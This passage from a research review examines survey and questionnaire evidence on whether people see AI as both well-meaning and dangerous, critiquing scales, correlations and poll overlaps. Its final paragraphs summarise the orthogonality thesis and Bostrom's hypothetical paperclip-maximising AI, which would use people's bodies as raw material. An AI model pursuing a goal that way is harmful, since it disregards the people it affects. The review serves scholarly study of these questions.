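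A high score from the formula does not mean that a person feels torn. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) uses the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, and who would look roughly neutral on an ordinary attitude scale. Hamlet is in agony, but the formula gives the same score to a heart patient who rates her surgeon 6 for benevolence and the operation 6 for danger, and she may feel no conflict. The mixed judgement about AI may likewise be a settled view for some people and an uncomfortable one for others. Researchers have to ask people which it is, for instance with "How torn do you feel about this assistant?"

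### How many people hold both views?

Pollsters usually publish a separate percentage for each question. Suppose 60% of people trust an AI and 70% fear it. At most 40% can fear it without trusting it, so at least 30% must both trust and fear it. That share could be as high as 60%, if everyone who trusts the AI also fears it. If the two judgements were independent, it would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The published percentages are therefore consistent with anything from a strong negative correlation between trust and fear to a strong positive one.

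In general, if *a*% of people give one answer and *b*% give the other, the share who give both is at least *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Quinnipiac's March poll put its questions to the same 1,397 adults, so these limits apply to it:

| Pair of answers | Least possible | If independent | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI (35%) and concerned about it (80%) | 15% | 28% | 35% |
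| Trust AI information at least most of the time (21%) and concerned about AI (80%) | 1% | 17% | 21% |

The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points, so the 1% can't be distinguished from zero. In addition, trust in information is a judgement of competence. So although the poll shows that a sizeable minority of Americans are both excited and concerned about AI, it doesn't show that anyone thinks AI is both well-meaning and dangerous.

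The limits are sometimes enough to compare groups. Among people who said they knew a good amount about AI, 44% were excited and 83% were concerned, so at least 27% were both. Among people who said they knew hardly anything, 12% were excited, so at most 12% were both. The combination was therefore more common among people who felt better informed, however the answers overlap. This fits prediction three, although a larger mixed group doesn't by itself show a positive correlation.

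Depending on the cut-off, the same survey answers can support the claim that most Americans see AI as both risky and beneficial, or that possibly none do. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% gave one of the top two answers on risk to society and 25.5% gave one of the top two on benefit, so the share who did both could be anywhere from zero to 25.5%. If "somewhat" also counts, the figures rise to 85.6% and 75.0%, and at least 60.6% must have done both. The cut-off should match the claim, and "somewhat" is a weak basis for saying that someone holds two strong views.

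The pollster has each person's answers, so they don't need to guess. Cross-tabulating the questions on trust and danger, or calculating the correlation between them, would show whether people who trust the AI also tend to consider it dangerous.

### Countries are not people

Gallup and Microsoft's survey of 37 countries found higher average worry in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But Gault also reports what Diego-Rosell calls a "very strong relationship" between frequent use, greater trust and lower worry. The pattern across countries can be the opposite of the pattern among people within them.

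Suppose, for example, that 60% of people in a rich country use AI every day, and that 40% of these users and 70% of non-users are worried about it. In a poorer country, 20% use it every day, and 10% of users and 40% of non-users are worried. The rich country has more users and more worry overall (52% against 34%), but in both countries users are less worried than non-users by 30 percentage points. Something other than AI use, such as news coverage or the job market, makes both groups more anxious in the rich country.

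US polls suggest the same thing may be happening in the US, where the public as a whole can use AI heavily and worry about it even though the heavy users worry less than other people. In one YouGov survey, 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 19% of everyone else. In the March 2026 YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects.

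This means that country averages can't test the three predictions. Some users may still hold mixed judgements, since 17% of the weekly users expected a negative effect and others may have seen both sides. It is also unclear whether experience reassures people or people who already trust AI use it more.

### Does the Jian questionnaire measure one thing or two?

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI comes from research on automation. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000. It has seven statements expressing trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five expressing distrust. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers have since reversed the ratings of the distrust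 statements and averaged all twelve.

This works badly for mixed judgements because people with very different views can get almost the same score. Someone who answers 6 to every trust and distrust item averages 4.3 after the reversal. Someone who answers 4 throughout averages 4.0, and someone who answers 2 throughout averages 3.7.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on AI with 1,485 US adults. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, where either the chatbot gave absurd answers (such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000) or the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

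The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed number of underlying attitudes, or factors, can account for the correlations among the answers. They used three common measures of fit:

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

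A one-factor model missed all three fit targets. A two-factor model, with trust and distrust as separate factors, met two of them but missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the trust items and the distrust items separately and never to combine them.

Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, weaker than the original −0.95 but still strong, so having two factors does not make the judgements independent. The −0.70 also combines people who had just watched an AI succeed with people who had just watched one fail, and the videos themselves pushed trust and distrust in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video. This figure better shows how people differ in their judgements of one system, and it is consistent with neither complete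 opposition nor complete independence.

The participants also rated how risky the situation in the video was, from 0 to 100, and these ratings are a better measure of hazard than the distrust items. When the AI performed well, the average risk rating was 39 for the car and 8 for the chatbot, but trust in them was similar, at 4.1 and 4.6 out of 7. Across all four videos, whether people saw a car or a chatbot accounted for 22% of the variation in risk ratings and less than 1% of the variation in trust. One would expect this if people can see that a well-functioning machine is doing a dangerous job. Failure, however, lowered trust and raised the risk rating a lot. The risk rating came from a single question about the situation, so it may include dangers unrelated to the AI.

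### The General Attitudes towards AI Scale

Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway designed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale as two subscales, with 12 positive items and 8 negative ones, each rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The positive items concern opportunities and benefits, such as AI's ability to help people feel happier. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* gives "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" as one of the negative items. Another states that organisations or people use AI for spying.

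Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale avoids the main problem with the Jian questionnaire, because they recommend against a single total, as *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* notes. But its items are about AI in general, so people may think of different systems for different items. Its positive items also measure perceived benefit more than benevolence. Someone can think AI will create economic opportunities without thinking that it cares about anyone.

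Some researchers combine the positive and negative items into one total anyway. *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* and *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* both describe a score from 20 to 100, with the negative items counted in reverse. The second study's figures show why this is a mistake. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.952 for the positive items and 0.955 for the negative ones, but 0.903 for all 20 together. If all the items measured one attitude, the full set should have had the highest alpha. Assuming that the items vary by similar amounts, the three figures imply a correlation of about zero between the subscales, so the nurses' enthusiasm for AI barely predicted their worries about it.

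A correlation near zero for this scale and one of −0.46 for the Jian questionnaire could both be accurate, because being wary of a chatbot is much more closely related to distrusting it than worrying about spying is to expecting economic growth. Faults in the questionnaires could also produce part of the difference. Newer instruments, such as the Human-AI Trust Scale, need the same scrutiny of their items.

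### Common faults and how to spot them

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This agreement bias creates mixed judgements that nobody holds. Imagine that 90% of a sample answer sincerely, half of them trusting AI without fearing it and half fearing it without trusting it. The other 10% agree with everything. Then 55% agree that they trust AI and 55% agree that they fear it. These totals correctly imply that at least 10% agreed with both statements, but everyone who did so was agreeing with everything and didn't mean it.

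The tendency to agree with any statement may have affected a result from Eom and colleagues. In their survey, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, and many people probably believed both, but some may have agreed without believing both. The survey also included two statements that are much harder to reconcile: that AI would make life better for the average person, and that it would make life worse. Counting the people who agreed strongly with both would give a rough idea of the bias. Asking "How risky?" with answers from "not at all" to "very", as Eom and colleagues did elsewhere, avoids the problem because there is no statement to agree with.

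Sampling can make this worse. Roser left out polls that use panels anyone can join, and cites one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% agreed. A researcher looking for an unusual combination of answers is especially likely to find careless respondents.

Reverse-worded items are a common remedy for agreement bias, but they cause other problems. Researchers include "The AI is unreliable" to catch people who have just agreed that it is reliable. But some people miss the reversal, interpret the opposite word differently from the researcher, or mildly agree with both statements because they have no strong view. Scharowski and Perrig cite a finding that careless answers from just 10% of respondents can distort the factors. Researchers can spot the problem when the items group by positive or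 negative wording regardless of topic.

Both the Jian questionnaire and the General Attitudes scale are open to this objection, because all their favourable items are positive in tone and all their unfavourable ones are negative. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that distinguishing trust from distrust makes theoretical sense and that the two relate differently to mood. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. However, the mood questionnaire also has separate lists of positive and negative words, so tone could explain some of that difference too.

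A better test is to write items of both tones for both judgements:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | This assistant tries to do what is good for people. | This assistant is indifferent to what happens to people. |
| Hazard | Any harm this assistant caused would be minor. | This assistant could cause serious harm. |

If answers group by row, people are distinguishing benevolence from hazard. If they group by column, they are responding to tone.

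Sometimes an item that fits badly is worth keeping. Grassini (2023) developed the AI Attitude Scale as a short measure of general attitudes in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*. The scale began with five items, one of them reverse-scored, and ended with four. Shortening a scale can make it more consistent. But when only one item concerns danger, it may fit badly because danger is a separate judgement, and dropping it would remove the evidence of that.

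Measuring each judgement with a single item makes the two look more independent than they are, because answers to one question contain a lot of chance variation, which weakens correlations. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't chance. If the true correlation is −0.60 and both reliabilities are 0.5, researchers will find about −0.30. They can't tell how reliable a single item is unless they ask it again later, so three or four items per judgement are much safer.

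A hazard score built from items that mention deceit or ill will is going to correlate negatively with benevolence, whatever people think about danger. Of the five distrust items in the Jian questionnaire, two describe the system as deceptive or underhanded, two express suspicion or wariness, and only one concerns harmful outcomes. "Sinister" in the General Attitudes scale also suggests ill will. Anyone who thinks an AI means well will reject such items, even if they think it could kill people by mistake. Researchers can check for this problem by recalculating the correlation without the items that mention motives. If the correlation becomes much weaker, the original score mostly measured perceived malice.

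## Do the two judgements vary independently in surveys?

Researchers have rarely asked the same people both whether AI means well and whether it is dangerous. In two large surveys that come close, perceived benevolence went with lower perceived risk, but the link was far from perfect, and the surveys' findings on competence conflict. Other researchers measured overall trust or perceived benefit instead. Their results help show how many people hold both views and why it matters whether one compares people or applications.

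### Benevolence and perceived risk

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews in 314 communities across China between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers collected 10,294 valid responses from adults aged 18 to 70. The researchers analysed 6,617 of these after excluding people who answered "do not know" to key questions, such as whether they would accept particular uses of AI.

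To measure trust, the researchers asked respondents to rate one statement each for benevolence, integrity and competence (the last was "Automated technological systems are competent"). Two more statements measured what the researchers call a trusting stance, a general readiness to engage with automated technology before knowing much about a particular system. For perceived risk, the researchers averaged the answers to eight statements about AI, covering worries such as job losses, privacy violations and biased algorithms. Because the trust statements were about automated technology rather than AI, some people may have had different systems in mind when they answered the two sets.

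The researchers used regression, which estimates how perceived risk differs between people who differ on one predictor but are alike on the others. They did the same for perceived benefit:

| Predictor | Coefficient for perceived risk | Coefficient for perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −0.198 | +0.028 |
| Trusting stance | +0.066 | +0.023 |
| Competence | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.134 |
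| Integrity | −0.019 (not significant) | +0.156 |
| AI literacy (self-rated) | +0.169 | +0.396 |

The coefficients appear to be in scale points. If so, people who rated AI one point higher on benevolence rated its risks about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. The risk statements were mostly about jobs, privacy and bias rather than AI with bad aims, so this result isn't true by definition. Perhaps people reason that a well-meaning system would respect their privacy, or perhaps they judge benevolence and risk from one overall feeling, as the affect heuristic predicts. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

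The link is weak, though. All five predictors together account for only 9% of the variation in perceived risk. No single predictor can account for more than the whole set, so the correlation between benevolence and risk can't be stronger than −0.30 (the square root of 0.09 is 0.30). The true correlation could be stronger than the measured one, because respondents rated benevolence with a single statement. If half the variation in those answers was due to chance, the limit would be about −0.42. Agreement bias also tends to make a negative correlation look weaker than it is.

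Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, measured a somewhat stronger link among people who use generative AI. They developed a questionnaire called the Human-AI Trust Scale with 1,546 people from online panels in China and the United States, then tested it on another 1,426. Its 22 statements form four factors. One is perceived risk, and the others are competence, benevolence and integrity combined, and affective trust, meaning emotional closeness to the AI. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two factors have in common:

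| Part of trust | Correlation with perceived risk, ignoring the sign | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.60 | 36% |
| Benevolence and integrity | 0.46 | 21% |
| Affective trust | 0.27 | 7% |

Sun and colleagues report all three correlations as positive, likely because they reversed the risk answers before calculating them, so that a high score meant low risk. That would fit with the 53.7% of people in the same sample who combined high trust with low perceived risk. If the answers were not reversed, the correlations would mean that people who trust AI more see more risk in it, which would be striking support for prediction three.

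They sorted people into six groups and described each group's trust and perceived risk as high, moderate or low. If we score these levels as 1, 0 and −1 as a rough check, perceived risk correlates at about −0.7 with competence and about −0.5 with both benevolence and integrity. These figures are close in size to the published correlations but negative, so those should almost certainly be read as negative too.

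The wording of the statements probably strengthens the correlation of −0.46. Four of the five risk statements come from the Jian questionnaire, including those that call the AI deceptive and underhanded, so the risk score partly measures perceived malice. Sun and colleagues treat this factor as a measure of distrust.

The benevolence statements are also narrow. They cover whether the AI would keep a confidence, want to listen, avoid criticising the user in front of others and take the user's worries seriously. Another is that it wouldn't knowingly hurt an organisation the user belongs to, but none is about people in general. The statement "My needs and desires are very important to AI" seems closer to benevolence than any of these, but in people's answers it grouped with affective trust, which had the weakest correlation with risk.

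Neither survey supports treating the two judgements as completely independent or completely opposed. If ratings follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of people above the median on both benevolence and risk would be 25% with no correlation, 20% with a correlation of −0.30, and 17% with a correlation of −0.46.

### Why the surveys disagree about competence

Competence had the strongest negative correlation with risk in the Human-AI Trust Scale, at −0.60. In the Chinese survey, it had a small positive correlation with risk, which disappeared after the researchers controlled for the other predictors. The samples differ, but differences in the risk statements probably explain much of the disagreement.

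Sun and colleagues' risk statements are about an AI that misleads or injures the person using it. Their competence statements include "The AI is reliable" and "I can trust the information presented to me by AI". The two factors overlap because an AI's errors can affect both. A chatbot that makes things up would score badly on reliability, and many people would also call it deceptive.

The Chinese survey's risk statements included job losses and privacy violations, which don't become less likely as AI improves, and a system has to be good at a job before it can replace the people who do it. *Beyond Risk Reduction* suggests that people who see AI as highly capable may also think it has more influence and autonomy. The researchers repeated their analysis for the most and least widely known AI products, and competence predicted higher perceived risk for at least one of the two groups.

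If this explanation is right, whether judgements of competence and hazard vary independently depends on the kind of harm people have in mind. Perceived competence should reduce fear that an AI will make mistakes, and may increase fear that it could cause harm on a large scale. A questionnaire that averages these fears could then show a correlation near zero, even if perceived competence is closely related to each one. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about several ways an AI could cause harm and calculating a separate correlation for each.

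In the Chinese survey, integrity also had no clear link with perceived risk after the researchers accounted for the other predictors, although they had expected a negative link. They suggest that an honest and fair system can still cause harm through failures or unintended consequences. This explanation makes sense for job losses, but less sense for bias and privacy, where a system that kept to accepted norms should cause less harm. The survey measured integrity with a single statement, so the result may also reflect poor measurement.

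### Does trust make people more vigilant?

The paper on the Chinese survey interprets the results as evidence of "vigilant trust", in which people are open to AI and stay aware of its risks. This interpretation is based on a theory of epistemic vigilance, according to which people constantly check the reliability of what others tell them, so they can be open to new information without believing all of it. A trusting person would therefore engage more with AI and notice more of both its benefits and its harms. This is a version of prediction three, and it resembles critical trust.

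The main evidence is that a trusting stance predicted higher ratings of both risk and benefit. But the coefficients are tiny. People who scored two points higher on trusting stance would rate risk about 0.13 points higher and benefit about 0.05 points higher. It is also odd that a trusting stance predicted a larger increase in perceived risk than in perceived benefit.

The second piece of evidence comes from respondents' ratings of how acceptable they found eleven applications, from household robots (the most acceptable) to virtual companions (the least). People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more accepting of it, with a correlation of +0.11, or about 1% shared variation. This shows that fear of AI didn't make these respondents reject it. However, people may accept a technology for reasons other than trust. The researchers suggest that expected benefits may outweigh the risks, or that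 people may see risk as a normal part of technological progress. A worker who sees no way to avoid AI might also call it acceptable.

The survey had no questions about vigilance, such as whether people check an AI's answers or look for information about its failures, so the researchers inferred vigilant trust from the pattern of coefficients. They acknowledge this and call for a dedicated scale.

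Agreement bias could produce the same pattern. Someone who agrees with most statements will score high on trusting stance, benefit and risk without being vigilant about anything. The researchers checked for such distortions by testing whether a single factor dominated the answers. It accounted for 21.5% of the variation, well below their threshold of 50%. But a bias far too weak to dominate the answers could still produce a correlation of 0.11.

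The researchers left out a second competence statement, which expressed wariness of automated technology and bears on both interpretations. They had planned to reverse the answers and average them with those to the first statement, but the two had a correlation of only 0.13. They dropped the wariness statement partly because reverse-worded statements often add noise and partly because it seemed to measure something else. If it added noise because people agreed with both statements, agreement bias may have affected other answers too. If it measured something else, then people's wariness of automated technology had little to do with how competent they thought the technology was, which would be more direct evidence for vigilant trust than anything in the regression.

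The results for AI literacy fit prediction three better than those for trusting stance. People who rated their own AI literacy more highly saw clearly more benefit in AI and also somewhat more risk, which is what we would expect if engaged people notice more of both. But seeing benefits is different from thinking an AI means well. To test prediction three, the researchers would have had to correlate benevolence with risk separately for people with high and low literacy, but they held literacy constant.

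Excluding the "do not know" answers might also have changed the results, because it removed 36% of valid respondents, who probably knew less about AI than the rest. If trust matters most to people who know little about a hazard, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich found, the exclusion could have weakened the link between benevolence and risk. But in separate analyses of the most and least widely known products, which included 9,027 and 8,139 people, benevolence still predicted lower risk and a trusting stance still predicted higher risk. The positive link between risk and acceptance was less robust, appearing for the best-known product but not for the least-known one.

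### How many people are high on both?

A correlation describes a whole sample, so researchers sometimes look for types of people instead. Sun and colleagues used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar combinations of scores. They settled on six groups:

| Group | Share | Trust | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High | Low |
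| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Moderate | Moderate |
| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate for competence, otherwise low | Low |
| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | High, but emotionally distant | Low |
| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low | High |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High | High |

Only the last group, about 53 people, clearly combined high trust with high perceived risk. The combination was rare in this sample mostly because very few people saw high risk at all. The two high-risk groups made up 8.3% of the sample, and the three groups high on benevolence and integrity made up 63.4%. If the two judgements were independent, 5.3% of the sample would be high on both. The actual share was 3.7%, which is lower, as a negative correlation would predict.

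That low level of fear is partly due to the sample. Sun and colleagues excluded people who had never used generative AI, which left out those who fear it enough to avoid it. The remaining participants, on average, estimated that they used it for more than half of their workload. The researchers also chose the number of groups partly by judgement, because one common measure of fit kept improving when they allowed seven or eight.

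The High-Risk Trusters and the Low-Risk Trusters both used AI for emotional support more often than the Moderate Trusters did, and both had slightly higher AI literacy. The emotional-support result among High-Risk Trusters is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people who valued emotional support were more likely to fear dependence. But both groups show these signs of engagement, which seems to go with high trust generally and doesn't explain why a few trusting people also see high risk.

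Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for types in a more representative sample. They analysed the answers of 5,255 US adults to a Pew survey from August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular problems, such as impersonation, biased decisions and job losses. Three others asked about trust in AI to make important decisions, excitement versus concern, and regulation. The analysis produced four classes:

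| Class | Share | Typical level of concern | Trust in AI for important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Lowest of the four | 38% trust it |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 46% distrust it |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 68% distrust it |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 79% distrust it |

Distrust rises with concern, which favours prediction one. No class combines trust with high concern. Despite its name, the AI Ambivalent class was the least concerned and the most excited.

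However, the classes may exaggerate how closely trust and concern are linked. Six of the nine questions were about concern, so the analysis mostly sorted people by how concerned they were. Rafe and colleagues also report Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was only 0.13 to 0.18 between trust and the six concerns, compared with 0.33 to 0.45 among the concerns themselves. In the two most concerned classes, about 32% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 21% of the Extreme Alarm class either trusted AI or weren't sure. These people make up about 20% of US adults, so the share who were in these classes and trusted AI is at most that.

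The rules for choosing the number of classes also make it harder to find a small mixed group. Rafe and colleagues rejected a five-class solution because its smallest class held 1.5% of the sample, below their minimum of 5%. The High-Risk Trusters in Sun and colleagues' study would also have fallen below that minimum.

Another result suggests that people separate competence from danger. Rafe and colleagues compared how the classes rated AI's driving with human driving. The Moderate Skeptics had the least favourable view of AI drivers, scoring slightly higher than the Extreme Alarm class (2.64 against 2.42) on a four-point scale where higher numbers favour humans. Rafe and colleagues attribute the difference to trust, but this is hard to accept because the Extreme Alarm class distrusted AI the most. A simpler explanation is that someone can be extremely worried about impersonation or privacy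 and still think AI drives fairly well.

An earlier survey found many more people with mixed views. According to Rafe and colleagues, Bao and others surveyed 2,700 US adults in 2020 and classified 28.5% as ambivalent. That survey asked about benefits as well as risks. Researchers can identify people who see both high benefits and high risks only if they ask enough questions about each, so the two studies don't necessarily show that mixed views became rarer.

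People seldom express both trust and distrust in the same post. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI. The model labelled 31% as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust and only 1% as expressing both. But in a test against human labels, it identified just 15% of the mixed posts, and half of its "mixed" labels were wrong. Correcting for both errors gives about 4%, close to the 3% among posts labelled by people. Even this is a rough estimate, because the test included only about 13 mixed posts. More importantly, these figures count posts rather than people, so they miss anyone who expresses trust in one post and distrust in another.

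People rarely discussed an AI's intentions in the same posts. Human labellers found that about 85% of the posts expressing trust referred to the AI's competence, and about 7% to its benevolence. A survey question about "trust" may therefore mostly measure whether people think AI works.

### Comparing people and comparing applications

When people rate the risk and value of many AI applications, researchers can calculate two correlations from the same ratings, and these can have opposite signs. To compare applications, they average everyone's ratings of each application and check whether those rated riskier are also rated less valuable. To compare people, they average each person's ratings of all the applications and check whether people who see more risk also see less value.

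Suppose two people, Anna and Tom, rate two applications from 1 to 5:

| | Translation app | Propaganda chatbot | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Value 5, risk 3 | Value 3, risk 5 | Value 4, risk 4 |
| Tom | Value 3, risk 1 | Value 1, risk 3 | Value 2, risk 2 |
| Application's average | Value 4, risk 2 | Value 2, risk 4 | |

Anna and Tom both think the chatbot is riskier and less valuable than the translation app, so the correlation across applications is negative. But Anna rates both value and risk higher than Tom does, so the correlation across people is positive. Only the correlation across people is evidence about whether a person who thinks well of AI also fears it.

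Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, may have found that people who see more value in AI applications also tend to see more risk. They asked 399 people in the US and the UK to each rate about half of 25 applications for "social value" and "social risk". Three questions measured value, such as whether an application raises living standards, and three measured risk, including risk to privacy. Applications rated more valuable tended to be rated less risky (a correlation of −0.57). Across people, their table gives a correlation of +0.20, but they write that value and risk were negatively associated, so the table may be missing a minus sign. In a preliminary study, 290 people rated AI in general, and the correlation across people was −0.31.

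If the +0.20 is right, it could mean that some people see both more good and more bad in AI, or that some people just tend to give high ratings. Averaging a dozen ratings per person makes that habit more visible.

Gabbiadini and colleagues probably swapped the value and risk labels in their results for applications. They report that people saw political propaganda chatbots as the most valuable and least risky application, and medical applications, such as assisted surgery, as the riskiest group, and they offer explanations for both findings. The averages they give are 3.00 for value and 2.79 for risk across applications, but 2.78 for value and 2.99 for risk across people. These should match, because they come from the same ratings. Swapping the labels for applications makes them match, and also makes propaganda chatbots the riskiest application and medical AI the most valuable group. The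 correlation of −0.57 stays the same either way.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements describing what AI might do or become in the next decade, from driving cars to determining warfare. Each person rated a random 15 of these for risk, benefit, likelihood and overall value. Risk and benefit were negatively correlated, at −0.52 across the 71 statements and −0.64 across people.

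The −0.64 looks like strong support for prediction one, at least for benefit. It is far stronger than the −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found for single hazards without time pressure. But averaging over 15 statements strengthens a correlation. Imagine that a person's general attitude to AI accounts for 20% of the variation in each rating, and that general attitudes to risk and benefit have a correlation of −0.80. Suppose the remaining variation is specific to each rating and unrelated to anything else. For any single statement, the correlation would be only 0.2 × −0.80, or −0.16. In an average of 15 ratings, the specific parts mostly cancel out, and the correlation becomes

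−0.80 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/15) = −0.63

The result from Brauner and colleagues is therefore compatible with a weak link between risk and benefit ratings for any one application. People can view AI favourably or unfavourably overall and still have mixed views of a particular system, such as one that diagnoses illness. The random selection of statements may also strengthen the correlation a little, since someone who got statements about warfare and surveillance would give higher average risk ratings and lower average benefit ratings than someone who got statements about health.

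The likelihood ratings are weak evidence in the other direction. People who thought AI was more likely to do these things saw both more risk (a correlation of +0.21) and more benefit (+0.14). This fits the idea that a more capable technology seems able to do more good and more harm. Neither study measured whether people thought AI means well, so the two studies support prediction one for benefit and value but don't test it for benevolence.

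### Did AI come to seem warmer as people worried more?

Surveys repeated over time could also show the two judgements rising together. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", and collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Over that period, people became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%, and their average competence fell by 8%.

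Warmth means seeming friendly and well-intentioned, so it overlaps with benevolence. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to calculate whether each metaphor was closer in meaning to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones, rather than asking people how warm AI seemed. One respondent compared AI to a dog that can be "gentle and loving" but might suddenly bite. This mixed judgement scored on the cold side, while "shoddy thief" scored on the warm side. A single score from cold to warm hides mixed views in the same way as a single scale from "concerned" to "excited".

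Cheng and colleagues asked about trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not about concern. Concern has risen over a longer period. Gabbiadini and colleagues cite an earlier US poll in which 37% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% in Pew's June 2026 poll. These polls don't show that concern rose during the months when the metaphors became warmer.

Even if perceived warmth and fear had both risen, we could infer little about individuals, because each month's sample was different and some people could have warmed to AI while others became more worried. A study that followed the same people over time could show whether those who came to see AI as warmer also became more afraid of it.

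### Results by part of trust

The regression coefficients from the Chinese survey compare people who are alike on the other predictors, so they can't be ranked against the correlations from the other studies. The last two rows are for comparison, because benefit and value are not parts of trust.

| Part of trust | Survey | Link with perceived risk or concern | Prediction favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
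| Benevolence | *Beyond Risk Reduction* | Coefficient −0.198; correlation no stronger than −0.30 | One, weakly |
| Benevolence and integrity | Sun and colleagues | Correlation about −0.46 | One, helped by the wording |
| Integrity | *Beyond Risk Reduction* | Coefficient −0.019, not significant | Two |
| Competence | *Beyond Risk Reduction* | Coefficient +0.017, not significant | Two |
| Competence | Sun and colleagues | Correlation about −0.60 | One |
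| Trusting stance | *Beyond Risk Reduction* | Coefficient +0.066 | Three, weakly |
| Affective trust | Sun and colleagues | Correlation about −0.27 | One, weakly |
| Trust in AI for important decisions | Rafe and colleagues | Cramér's V of 0.13 to 0.18; distrust rises with concern | One, weakly |
| Perceived benefit | Brauner and colleagues | Correlation −0.64 across people | One |
| Social value | Gabbiadini and colleagues | Correlation −0.31 for AI in general; sign unclear for 25 applications | One, with doubts |

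## What experiments show about the causes of the mixed judgement

Surveys show which judgements go together but not what causes them. In the Chinese survey, people who rated AI as more benevolent saw slightly less risk in it, but something else about those people could explain both answers. In an experiment, researchers change one feature of an AI, decide at random who sees which version, and compare the ratings.

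Few experimenters have asked about trustworthiness and danger together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies that did. Describing an AI as more intelligent nearly always made it seem more trustworthy, but the effect on how dangerous it seemed varied from study to study.

### Warmth and competence

Many social psychologists think that people judge each other mainly on two dimensions, warmth and competence. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), warmth concerns whether someone intends to help or harm us, and competence concerns whether they can act on that intention. Warmth is the primary judgement.

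People also judge machines by their warmth and competence. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI they saw as warm and preferred AI agents that seemed less competent.

If danger depends on intentions and on the ability to carry them out, the effect of an AI's competence on danger depends on whether it means well. Telling people that an AI has become more capable might therefore reassure those who think it means well and frighten those who don't. But this reasoning covers only harm that an AI intends, not harm from error, misuse, scale or dependence.

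A friendly manner may also build less trust than expected. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 interactions with language models that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and competence generally had larger effects than empathy, but the researchers concluded that trust depended less on social warmth than on whether the model seemed coherent and consistent.

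### The orthogonality thesis

Myers and Everett wanted to know whether people treat intelligence as a sign of good intentions. They took the question from a debate in AI safety about the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended in 2012 and 2013. According to the thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals, could have more or less any final goal.

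Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it became more intelligent, it would make more paperclips, and it might eventually use people's bodies as raw material, even if it hated no one. Armstrong makes the same point about intelligence and goals by asking how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

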